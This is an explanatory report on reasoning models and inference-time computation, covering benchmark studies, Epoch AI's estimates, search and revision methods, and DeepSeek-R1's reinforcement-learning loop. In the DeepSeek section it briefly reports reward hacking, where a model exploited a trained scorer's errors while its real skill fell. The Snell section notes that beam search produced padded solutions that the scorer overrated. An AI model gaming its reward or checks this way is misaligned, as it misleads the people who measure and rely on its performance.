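A solver needs a plan in the correct format, however. On FOLIO, the theorem prover could not run 17 percent of the large model's plans, and the researchers used random guesses as the answers to those questions. If a third of the guesses were right, the plans that ran gave the correct answer about 77 percent of the time, which would beat written steps. Smaller models wrote unusable plans more often, Llama 3.1 8B for 29 percent of the FOLIO questions and Mistral 7B for 47 percent. A small model that could gain a lot from a solver may therefore be unable to use one reliably.

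### Tasks where written steps lower accuracy

Some scores fell when models wrote out their steps, but worse reasoning was not always the cause. On PiQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 89.8 to 84.6 percent. The software that extracts the final answer failed on 4.6 percent of the model's step-by-step responses and on almost none of its direct ones. These failures could therefore explain most of the drop.

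*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chain of thought hurts models on six tasks from psychology that people do worse at when they deliberate. For example, people are worse at picking a face out of a set of photographs if they first try to describe it in words.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* found that chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy on three kinds of task: implicit statistical learning, visual recognition, and classification where the pattern has exceptions. In implicit statistical learning, people pick up a regularity from examples without being able to state it, such as which letter sequences a hidden set of rules allows. Trying to state the rule can replace a good intuition with a bad rule. Exceptions cause a related problem, because a simple rule gives the wrong answer for each of them.

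The parallel with people therefore held for only half of the tasks. Deliberation can hurt people for reasons that may not apply to a model, such as limited working memory, so tasks where it hurts people are worth testing on models but may not show the same harm.

Newer models with trained reasoning show similar differences between tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really means but hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about which part of a sentence a word applies to. The paper attributes the losses to models sometimes starting with a correct intuition and then reasoning their way to a wrong answer.

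*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) covers theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. Models failed more often when they reasoned longer. Limiting the reasoning reduced the problem, so length probably caused some of the failures, though models may also write more on harder questions. Models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a way to justify one. They did better when made to reason first and compare their answer with the options afterwards.

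### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, usually wrote some steps on mathematics problems unprompted. Comparing the two therefore mostly means comparing a short chain of thought with a long, trained one, and o1's gains were in addition to those already achieved by prompting. On GPQA Diamond, the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored about 49 percent in tests by Epoch AI, and o1 scored 75 percent.

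A gain of 26 points is hard to compare with a gain on another test, where each point may be easier or harder to win. Almost a year after o1-preview, Epoch AI therefore converted such gains into compute-equivalent gains. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute.
2. Find the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
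3. Divide that by the compute used to pretrain the non-reasoning model.

Suppose the fitted curve is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.1 × (log₁₀ C − 25)))

where C is pretraining compute in FLOPs and the constants are invented. A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs scores 50 percent. If its reasoning version scores 75 percent, the curve reaches that score at about 10^26 FLOPs, so the compute-equivalent gain is 10. If the reasoning version scores 90 percent, the curve gives 10^27 and the gain is 100. The last 15 points multiply the result as much as the first 25 did, because the curve flattens near the top.

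Epoch AI's estimate for o1 and GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Epoch AI repeated the calculation with other OpenAI reasoning models and with two mathematics tests, the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME. Results for Anthropic's Claude models were broadly similar. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models most likely took less than 20 percent more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts. It also thinks the gain from reasoning training on these benchmarks is plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer or from mixture-of-experts designs.

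### Training and longer thinking

Users can turn extended thinking on or off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, which makes it possible to roughly separate the gain from reasoning training from the gain from thinking longer. Epoch AI estimated the first by comparing the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and the second by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off and on. The two contributed about equally. Because compute-equivalent gains multiply, a tenfold total gain would mean a gain of about 3.2 times from each.

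This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Anthropic described the newer model as an upgraded version of the older one, so it may include other improvements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also used more computation even with thinking turned off, because it wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Part of the gain that Epoch AI attributes to training may therefore come from longer answers.

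Extended thinking then multiplied the output by another 10 to 20, so an answer with thinking on was about 20 to 60 times as long as one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A tenfold increase in pretraining compute would also raise the compute needed per answer, but by much less. At a constant ratio of training text to parameters, the model would be about 3.2 times as large (the square root of 10), and each token would take about 3.2 times as much compute. Reasoning saved a great deal of training compute on these tests but increased the compute needed for every answer.

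### How far to trust the estimates

Epoch AI calls its own method suspicious in several ways. Larger token budgets for the reasoning model tend to produce larger gains, so the result depends on the budget. Few models have both a published score and a usable compute estimate, and some may have been trained on the test questions.

The pairing of models is partly guesswork. Epoch AI compared o3 with GPT-4o, but OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. DeepSeek had used an early version of DeepSeek-R1 to help train DeepSeek-V3, so the difference between the two would be an unreliable measure of what reasoning training adds. Epoch AI also had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve.

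One bias probably makes the estimates too low. Later GPT models had better training methods as well as more compute, so a curve fitted to their scores rises faster than compute alone would explain. The steeper curve makes the extra compute needed to match the reasoning model's score look smaller than it is.

Very large compute-equivalent gains describe models that nobody could build today, because there is not enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude beyond the largest current ones. The measure is therefore useful for comparing improvements, but not for planning training runs. The estimates are good evidence that the improvement was large on these three tests, but weak evidence that the factor was 10 rather than, say, 4 or 30.

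### Which benchmarks moved

All three tests have definite answers, and two of them cover mathematics. To see whether the gains extended to other kinds of tasks, Epoch AI compared the average scores of matching reasoning and non-reasoning models on every benchmark for which it had both. About 10 percent of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points.

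The size of the gain varied widely between benchmarks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the compute-equivalent gain on the mock AIME was four times that on GPQA Diamond. Non-reasoning models had been improving slowly on the mock AIME, and reasoning models rose well above their trend. Reasoning made almost no difference on GeoBench, where a model guesses the latitude and longitude of a photograph, or on Lech Mazur's creative-writing benchmark. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview in personal writing and editing.

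Epoch AI thinks some benchmarks rose more than others mainly because their answers are easier to check. An AIME answer gives a much clearer training signal than a short story. Developers have also worked harder on mathematics than on identifying where photographs were taken, and weak image understanding may limit GeoBench scores however long the model reasons.

Two benchmarks do not fit this explanation well. VPCT, a test of simple physics in pictures, also depends on image understanding, yet reasoning models do notably better on it. AidanBench asks for creative answers to open-ended questions. When Epoch AI looked at its ranking, o1, two versions of o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro were ahead of GPT-4.5, which has a reputation for good writing and probably had more training compute. Epoch AI still thinks ease of checking matters in general but says the gain on a particular benchmark is hard to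 predict. A separate section covers later evidence on writing and professional judgement, which tests the explanation more directly.

The breadth of these gains seems to conflict with the prompting results, which showed little improvement outside mathematics and logic. Trained reasoning may help with more tasks than prompted steps do, but the comparisons also differ in other ways. Sprague and colleagues changed only the prompt, while some of Epoch AI's pairs may include unrelated improvements, as with Claude. Epoch AI's models also used far more computation on each answer.

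Benchmark developers prefer questions with clear answers because those are easy to score, and reasoning training should work best on such questions. The share of real work that reasoning leaves unchanged could therefore be much higher than the 10 percent of benchmarks that did not improve.

### Fourteen points a year against six

People sometimes take the trend at the frontier as evidence that reasoning sped up AI progress in general. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning and non-reasoning models on its capabilities index. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6.

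These rates do not come from a controlled comparison. The non-reasoning line runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning line from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The two lines overlap for less than six months. Investment, chips, training data and pretraining methods all changed between the two periods, and any of these could have sped up progress.

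The non-reasoning line stops at GPT-4.5 only because Epoch AI counts all later models as reasoning models, but direct-answer models continued to improve. Two of them came out in July 2025, when the older line would have reached about 138. Qwen3-235B Instruct scored 139.0, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.6.

When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already about 5 points above the other. Adding reasoning to a model could produce that one-time jump without making later progress faster. To explain the steeper slope, reasoning would have to keep adding more over time, for example because developers expanded reasoning training or let models think for longer. Otherwise, other improvements must explain the slope.

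The two Qwen3-235B models from July 2025 offer a closer comparison because Alibaba released them on the same day and at the same size. The thinking version scored 144.8 points (90 percent interval 142.7 to 147.6) and the direct version scored 139.0 (135.4 to 141.0), so the intervals do not overlap. The pair still does not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because the thinking version also uses more computation per answer and the rest of their post-training may differ.

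The difference of about 6 points is close to the initial gap between the two lines. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises by that much in about five months. Record-setting reasoning models gained about 26 points between September 2024 and June 2026, so a one-time switch to reasoning like Alibaba's would account for only a small part of the difference between GPT-4o and the best models of 2026.

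## Spending more computation on each question

A thinking mode uses extra computation to produce one long chain of reasoning. Developers can also use it to generate separate attempts, search through partial solutions, or correct an answer over several rounds. How much any of these methods helps depends mainly on how often the model gets the question right in a single attempt and whether anything can check the result.

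### Five methods

The simplest method, majority voting, samples several independent answers and returns the most common one. It doesn't require a verifier, but the answers must be easy to compare, as numbers are. It works when the wrong answers vary enough that none is as common as the correct one. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, the correct answer will almost always be the most common among 100 attempts.

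Now suppose the model makes the same mistake 45 percent of the time, perhaps because it tends to misread a condition. Out of 100 votes, the right answer gets about 30 and the mistake about 45, so voting picks the right answer only about 4 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a single attempt. Adding more attempts makes voting even less accurate. A perfect verifier needs only one correct attempt, and ten attempts include at least one with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent.

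In best-of-n, the model writes n answers and the system returns the one that such a verifier scores highest. Most verifiers make mistakes, which limits how much extra attempts can help. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones, and the model is right once in 100 attempts. The verifier then accepts about five wrong answers for every right one, so an accepted answer is right only about 17 percent of the time, however many attempts the model makes. With best-of-n, accuracy can even fall as n grows. Hariri and colleagues attribute this to the larger pool of answers, which is more likely to contain a wrong one that the verifier overrates.

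A third method, tree search, scores partial solutions. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a scoring model rates them, and the model continues only the best ones, each in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Then a complete attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. If the scoring model rated every step correctly, the model would need about two tries per step, or about 40 single-step tries in all.

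Real scoring models are imperfect, and their errors can compound, so longer solutions need more accurate scoring. A 1 percent error that compounds over 20 steps grows to 22 percent, but over 500 steps it becomes a factor of about 145. A consistent score for a partial solution should match the average score of its possible next steps, weighted by how likely the model is to write them. Zhu and Lu (2026) proved in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that if the mismatch is at most proportional to 1/T for a solution of T steps, the computation needed for a suitable search grows as a power of T instead of exponentially.

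In revision, the model reads its earlier attempt, sometimes with comments on it, and writes a new one. This suits answers that are nearly right, but the model can also change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The last method is to lengthen a single chain. Developers can train a model to write more, or block the token that would end its reasoning and add a cue to continue. *s1* (2025) reports 57 percent on the 2024 AIME with about 7,320 thinking tokens per question. In its experiments, the gains from more thinking eventually flattened, or the model reached the limit on how much text it could process. A single chain also never starts over, so the model must notice an early mistake to recover from it.

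### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024), which came out a month before o1-preview, tested whether these methods could replace a larger model. The researchers used Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 MATH questions. They had the model attempt each question 2,048 times and sorted the questions into five equal groups by its success rate, so the difficulty levels were specific to this model.

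They trained a step-scoring model without human labels. The base model wrote many possible endings from each step of a solution, and the step's score was the share of those endings that reached the right answer. They then compared beam search with best-of-n, using up to 256 attempts.

On the two easiest groups of questions, beam search became less accurate as it used more computation. It found solutions that the scoring model scored too highly, including some padded with repetitive steps and some only one or two steps long. On the third and fourth groups, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, because steering the model helped it reach correct answers it rarely produced unaided. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

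How much revision helped also depended on the difficulty of the question. Prompting alone does little to make models correct their own mistakes, so Snell and colleagues fine-tuned a model to revise its answers, using sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. The fine-tuned model still turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising, so the researchers used a vote or a verifier to choose among the revisions. The model did best on easy questions when all the computation went to successive revisions, while harder questions usually needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts.

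Choosing the method according to each question's difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the 2,048 attempts per question used to estimate difficulty.

The comparison with a larger model counted both training and use. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and later generates I tokens uses 6ND + 2NI FLOPs in total. Making it M times larger multiplies both terms by M. For the same total, the small model can instead generate more text for each question, by a factor of

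M + 3 × (D/I) × (M − 1)

With M = 14, the factor depends heavily on how much people use the model. If the larger model would generate 0.16 times as many tokens as it trained on, the small model can write about 258 times as much per question. The factor falls to about 63 at 0.79 times and about 16 at 22 times, because the larger model's training compute is spread over more answers.

The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, and its advantage was greatest when the model would generate little text over its lifetime. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, and often when use was heavy. Extra attempts help only if the small model sometimes produces the right answer. If it solves a question once in 10,000 attempts, 258 attempts raise the chance of success to only about 2.5 percent, even with a perfect verifier. A larger model may solve the same question regularly.

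The setup probably favoured the small model somewhat, because Snell and colleagues enlarged the other model without giving it more training text, although developers usually increase both. They also tested only one base model on one mathematics benchmark, and they either trained it for revision or added a specially trained verifier.

### Later work on small models and search

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found a larger advantage for small models on the same kind of test. With a well-chosen search method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. The best method depended on the answering model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the question. The model sizes in these comparisons exclude the scoring model, which also needs memory and computation.

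No method has been best everywhere. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models of 7 to 235 billion parameters. They found that the best method varied with question difficulty, compute budget and type of reasoning model. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) likewise finds no general law for how accuracy grows with inference compute, partly because the methods work so differently.

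*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) chooses a small model's pretraining budget and its number of attempts at each question together. It concludes that planning for repeated attempts favours training the model on more text than is usual for its size.

The larger change came from reasoning training, which lets models check steps, try alternatives and correct themselves within one chain of thought. Users therefore get some of the benefits of search and revision without a separate system. That advantage may not extend far beyond mathematics, and MATH cannot be used to check because it contains only mathematics problems.

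### Nine models on eight tasks

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on a wider range of tasks. The conventional models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The reasoning models were o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking. Most models answered every question five times.

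The tasks included AIME, GPQA Diamond and Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. In the calendar task, the model has to find a meeting time that fits everyone's availability, time zones and priorities. In the maze task, it reads a maze as text and answers questions about the path. In the spatial task, it reads a description of where places lie relative to one another and answers questions about relations not stated in the description.

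The researchers also created two tasks from NP-hard problems, which no known method can solve quickly in all large cases. In 3SAT, the model must set true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list holds. In the travelling salesman problem, it must find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

The table gives average scores in percent for four of the tasks.

| Task | Reasoning models | Conventional models |
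|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | o3-mini 96.1; o1 88.9; DeepSeek-R1 81.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.9 |
| Shortest round trip | o3-mini 56.4; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 47.7; DeepSeek-R1 46.7; o1 45.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 13.4, the best of the four |
| Calendar planning | o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1: at least 80 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B: below 50 |
| Mazes | o1 and o3-mini: about 80 | about 40 to 50 |

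Reasoning training helped unevenly across models and tasks. On the mazes, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking scored below Llama 3.1 405B, which has no such training. In calendar planning, o3-mini did far worse than the other leading reasoning models, although it was the best at both NP-hard tasks. Scores varied less on the spatial task, where o1 scored highest at 83.8 percent and Gemini 2 Flash Thinking matched the conventional models.

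Gains also varied within a subject. On GPQA Diamond, the five reasoning models scored 72 to 78 percent overall, but more than 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. They wrote more on the chemistry questions without doing better on them. Balachandran and colleagues suggest that physics questions more often break down into simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology questions depend more on specialist knowledge.

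On AIME, every model did worse on the new 2025 questions than on those from 1983 to 2024. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 40 percent to 1 percent, and the reasoning models lost 7 to 30 points. Familiarity with the older questions, which had been public for longer, may explain part of the drop.

Reasoning training explains only part of the large gaps in the table, because the conventional models could write at most 4,096 tokens, while three of the reasoning models had limits of 32,768 or 65,536. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

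### Harder problems and the value of a verifier

More reasoning helped less as problems became harder. The round-trip questions ranged from 6 cities, with 60 possible routes, to 13 cities, with about 240 million. Even the best models struggled once there were about 10 cities. The models' outputs stopped getting longer at around 11 cities, although accuracy continued to fall. In calendar planning, outputs kept getting longer as the constraints tightened, and accuracy held up better.

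Reasoning models may have done so much better on 3SAT than on round trips because 3SAT solutions are easier to check. A proposed solution can be tested one condition at a time, whereas checking that a route is the shortest is about as hard as finding the shortest route, so a model cannot easily verify its answer. Even on 3SAT, the reasoning models' accuracy dropped sharply on the hard questions with more than 10 variables.

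To see what better checking could add, Balachandran and colleagues simulated a perfect verifier by counting a question as solved if any of the five attempts was right. Compared with the average attempt, this raised most models' scores by 10 to 15 points on both NP-hard tasks and by 15 to 25 on the mazes. Reasoning models gained too, so they could sometimes solve questions that they got wrong on other attempts.

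The researchers then gave GPT-4o up to 256 attempts. On a set of easier round trips, its score with a perfect verifier rose from 42 to 95 percent, close to o1's score. On a harder set, it barely improved. Snell and colleagues also found that repeated attempts helped only where the model already had some chance of success. On AIME 2025, the score rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of attempts doubled.

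GPT-4o scored within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's average on GPQA Diamond when it had five attempts at each question and only one had to be right. Balachandran and colleagues take this as a sign that simpler training could have produced much of the reasoning models' gain. The evidence is weak, because five random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76 percent of the time. The maze and spatial questions are also multiple-choice.

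The verifier was also unrealistic in the tests of revision. GPT-4o and o1 criticised their own answers, and the critic could see the correct answer but was not allowed to reveal it. For GPT-4o, revision helped more than independent attempts on easy round-trip problems but less on AIME, perhaps because it was worse at explaining flaws in a mathematical solution. In ordinary use, the critic would not know the answer, so revision would probably help less.

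### Apple's three ranges of difficulty

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning on puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the conventional DeepSeek-V3. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

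On small puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. As puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, despite being well below their token limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned problem-solving methods that generalise.

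*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that some answers were too long for the output limit, that some river puzzles had no solution, and that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Its author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, but the objections can be checked independently. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. At ten tokens per move, listing them would take about 330,000 tokens. In river puzzles with more than three pairs, the boat held three people, and with that boat no solution exists for six or more pairs.

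A small error rate could also look like a collapse. Suppose a model makes each Hanoi move correctly 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. It would complete the shortest solution 77 percent of the time with 8 disks, 36 percent with 10 and less than 2 percent with 12. A model could therefore follow the right procedure and still fail over thousands of moves, which would also explain why providing an explicit algorithm did not help.

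The objections weaken the broad conclusion about reasoning, especially for the largest puzzles, but not the results on small and medium puzzles, which are consistent with the Microsoft study and Snell and colleagues' work. The drop in reasoning length is harder to interpret. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their limits. If so, they may stop early because a full answer would not fit.

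### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where more reasoning makes answers worse. One task is to count the fruits when someone has an apple and an orange. The answer is always two, but the prompt also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code.

They varied length by setting a reasoning budget, or by turning reasoning off where they could. They also let the model choose its own length, took five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

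When a question included irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to about 85 to 90 percent as it reasoned longer. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with irrelevant mathematics, and its accuracy rose with more reasoning when the question included irrelevant code. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the distracting details.

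DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70 to 30 percent with five distractors, but only when the researchers did not set its reasoning budget. Difficulty with a question may itself make an answer longer, so this result does not show that length caused the errors. The drop for Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that it did, because it also appeared when the researchers set the budget.

Longer reasoning had mixed effects on two other tasks. When models predicted students' grades without examples, it led some of them to rely on plausible but misleading features. Providing a few worked examples mostly fixed this. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, a model's longer answers were generally less accurate than its shorter ones, but some models scored higher when given a larger reasoning budget.

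Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose failures, so the results cannot show how often longer reasoning hurts in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. The risk is greatest when a simple question comes with a lot of irrelevant material, such as loosely related documents from a search.

### How problem size affects accuracy and length

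In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Laber, Shafi and colleagues measured how quickly accuracy falls as a problem grows. They tested five models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, checking whether a string has an odd number of ones, and picking an item from a list. Each task ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 problems at each size.

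Accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of items n. If it starts near 100 percent and falls towards zero, the formula is approximately

accuracy = e^(−n/ν)

where ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how large a problem the model can handle. For addition, ν was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. In this simplified form, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2 percent of the time, and the largest about 76 percent. An exponential decline is what one would expect if every extra number carried the same risk of a mistake, here about 3.7 percent for the smallest model and 0.3 percent for the largest.

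Larger models could handle longer problems, but doubling a model's size raised ν by a factor of only about 1.6 on addition. Among correct answers, the number of tokens grew as a power of n, and larger models did not consistently need fewer tokens than smaller ones.

Assuming a perfect verifier, independent attempts, and equally long answers from both models, these results allow a rough estimate of when a small model with many attempts needs less computation than a large one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model uses about one forty-seventh of the computation per token, but its success rate falls much faster as the count of numbers grows. For 10 numbers, it needs about 33 times less computation per correct answer. The two models need equal computation at about 110 numbers, and at 150 the large model needs about four times less. The example is useful only as a simple case of a task with many steps,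 since a calculator would do better than either model.

### Who pays for longer reasoning

Longer reasoning makes every answer cost more, and users cannot easily predict how much more because the number of tokens varies between attempts at the same question, even when every attempt is right. In the Microsoft study, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, and their scores were within 3 points of each other.

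The highest scores can require far more computation. If each doubling of attempts adds 5 points, gaining 20 points takes 16 times as much. Developers can pay for this on a short benchmark to set a record, but few users could afford it on every question.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of models reaching a given benchmark score had been falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The estimate does not account for any increase in the number of tokens per answer.

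Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, and Epoch AI disagree about how long the extra cost of reasoning for longer will last. Ord argues that users must pay for gains from longer reasoning each time they use them, unlike gains from pretraining. Epoch AI expects the extra cost to be shorter-lived because better models and cheaper computation soon make the same performance less expensive.

If a task costs $10 today and its cost falls tenfold a year, it will cost 10 cents in two years. If the cost falls threefold a year, reaching 10 cents will take just over four years. Someone who needs the same task done every year would benefit in either case, but someone who always wants the best available result may keep paying more as developers use longer reasoning to get better results.

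The progress of small models supports Epoch AI's position for abilities that benchmarks measure. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, reached o3's level on the capabilities index about a year after o3. But if it writes longer reasoning chains than o3, it saves less per answer than per token.

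## DeepSeek-R1 and the small models trained on its reasoning

OpenAI published little about how it trained o1. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, and published both its parameters and its training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls the model "quite influential". DeepSeek also used R1's reasoning to train six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

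### The training loop

R1 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek built it on the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base. The company first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, using only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so R1-Zero had no worked examples to imitate. Each training step went through the same loop:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
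2. A program checks every answer. It compares a mathematical result with an answer key, or runs code against tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
3. The program scores each answer against the other answers to the same question.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens in above-average answers more probable and those in below-average answers less probable.

The score in the third step, called the advantage, is

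advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Take a group of 8 answers, 2 of them correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer scores 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it scores +2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight are right. (R1-Zero also earned a separate reward, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places, which this example ignores.)

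A question is therefore useful only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. With 16 attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of this is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. That is 1.6 percent for a question the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, 56 percent at a success rate of 5 percent, almost 100 percent at 50 percent, and 15 percent at 99 percent. Training works best on problems that a program can check and that the model already solves some of the time.

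Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training on a correct answer also reinforces any mistakes and detours in it. This evens out over many answers, because training reinforces reasoning steps that usually lead to right answers more than it discourages them. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward from a partly written answer. This is hard to do accurately for long reasoning, because the model may later correct what it has written. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), uses the group's average reward instead. In a test on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting and came close only after careful tuning.

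Guo and colleagues avoided trained scoring models for reasoning problems because the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer's errors, a problem called reward hacking. When they used a trained scorer for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. A later section covers attempts to reward models without an answer key.

### What R1-Zero learned, and what it started with

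R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. On MATH, it soon reached 90 to 95 percent on the three easiest of the five difficulty levels, and its score on the hardest level rose from about 55 to 90 percent.

Its answers also grew much longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. The model was presumably correct more often when it checked its work, so the updates made checking more likely.

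DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, and the supplement to the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek-R1 paper reports that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models. Reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened behaviors the base model had already learned.

To test this, Guo and colleagues applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so it could not have learned from reasoning models. It scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the version with ordinary instruction training. Long reasoning can therefore emerge without examples from an earlier reasoning model, though Qwen2-Math-7B was probably trained on many ordinary worked solutions.

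In early trials by Guo and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture of experts repeatedly failed to improve on AIME. Their answers got longer but became repetitive. Guo and colleagues conclude that this kind of training needs a sufficiently large base model, but Qwen2-Math-7B improved despite being the same size as one of the models that failed. Its specialised mathematical training probably let it solve enough problems to produce a learning signal.

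R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 itself in four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning.
2. More reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning that added trained scorers for helpfulness and safety.

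DeepSeek puts the cost of training both models at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour. That figure excludes the cost of pretraining V3-Base.

### R1 and V3 compared by kind of task

DeepSeek-V3 is built on the same base model as R1 but answers without long reasoning. The table shows both models' scores in percent, as reported by Guo and colleagues.

| Kind of task | Benchmark | V3 | R1 | Change |
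|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| Contest programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| Graduate-level science | GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
| Questions about long documents | FRAMES | 73.3 | 82.5 | +9.2 |
| Academic subjects | MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 |
| Fixing real software | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| Short facts, English | SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
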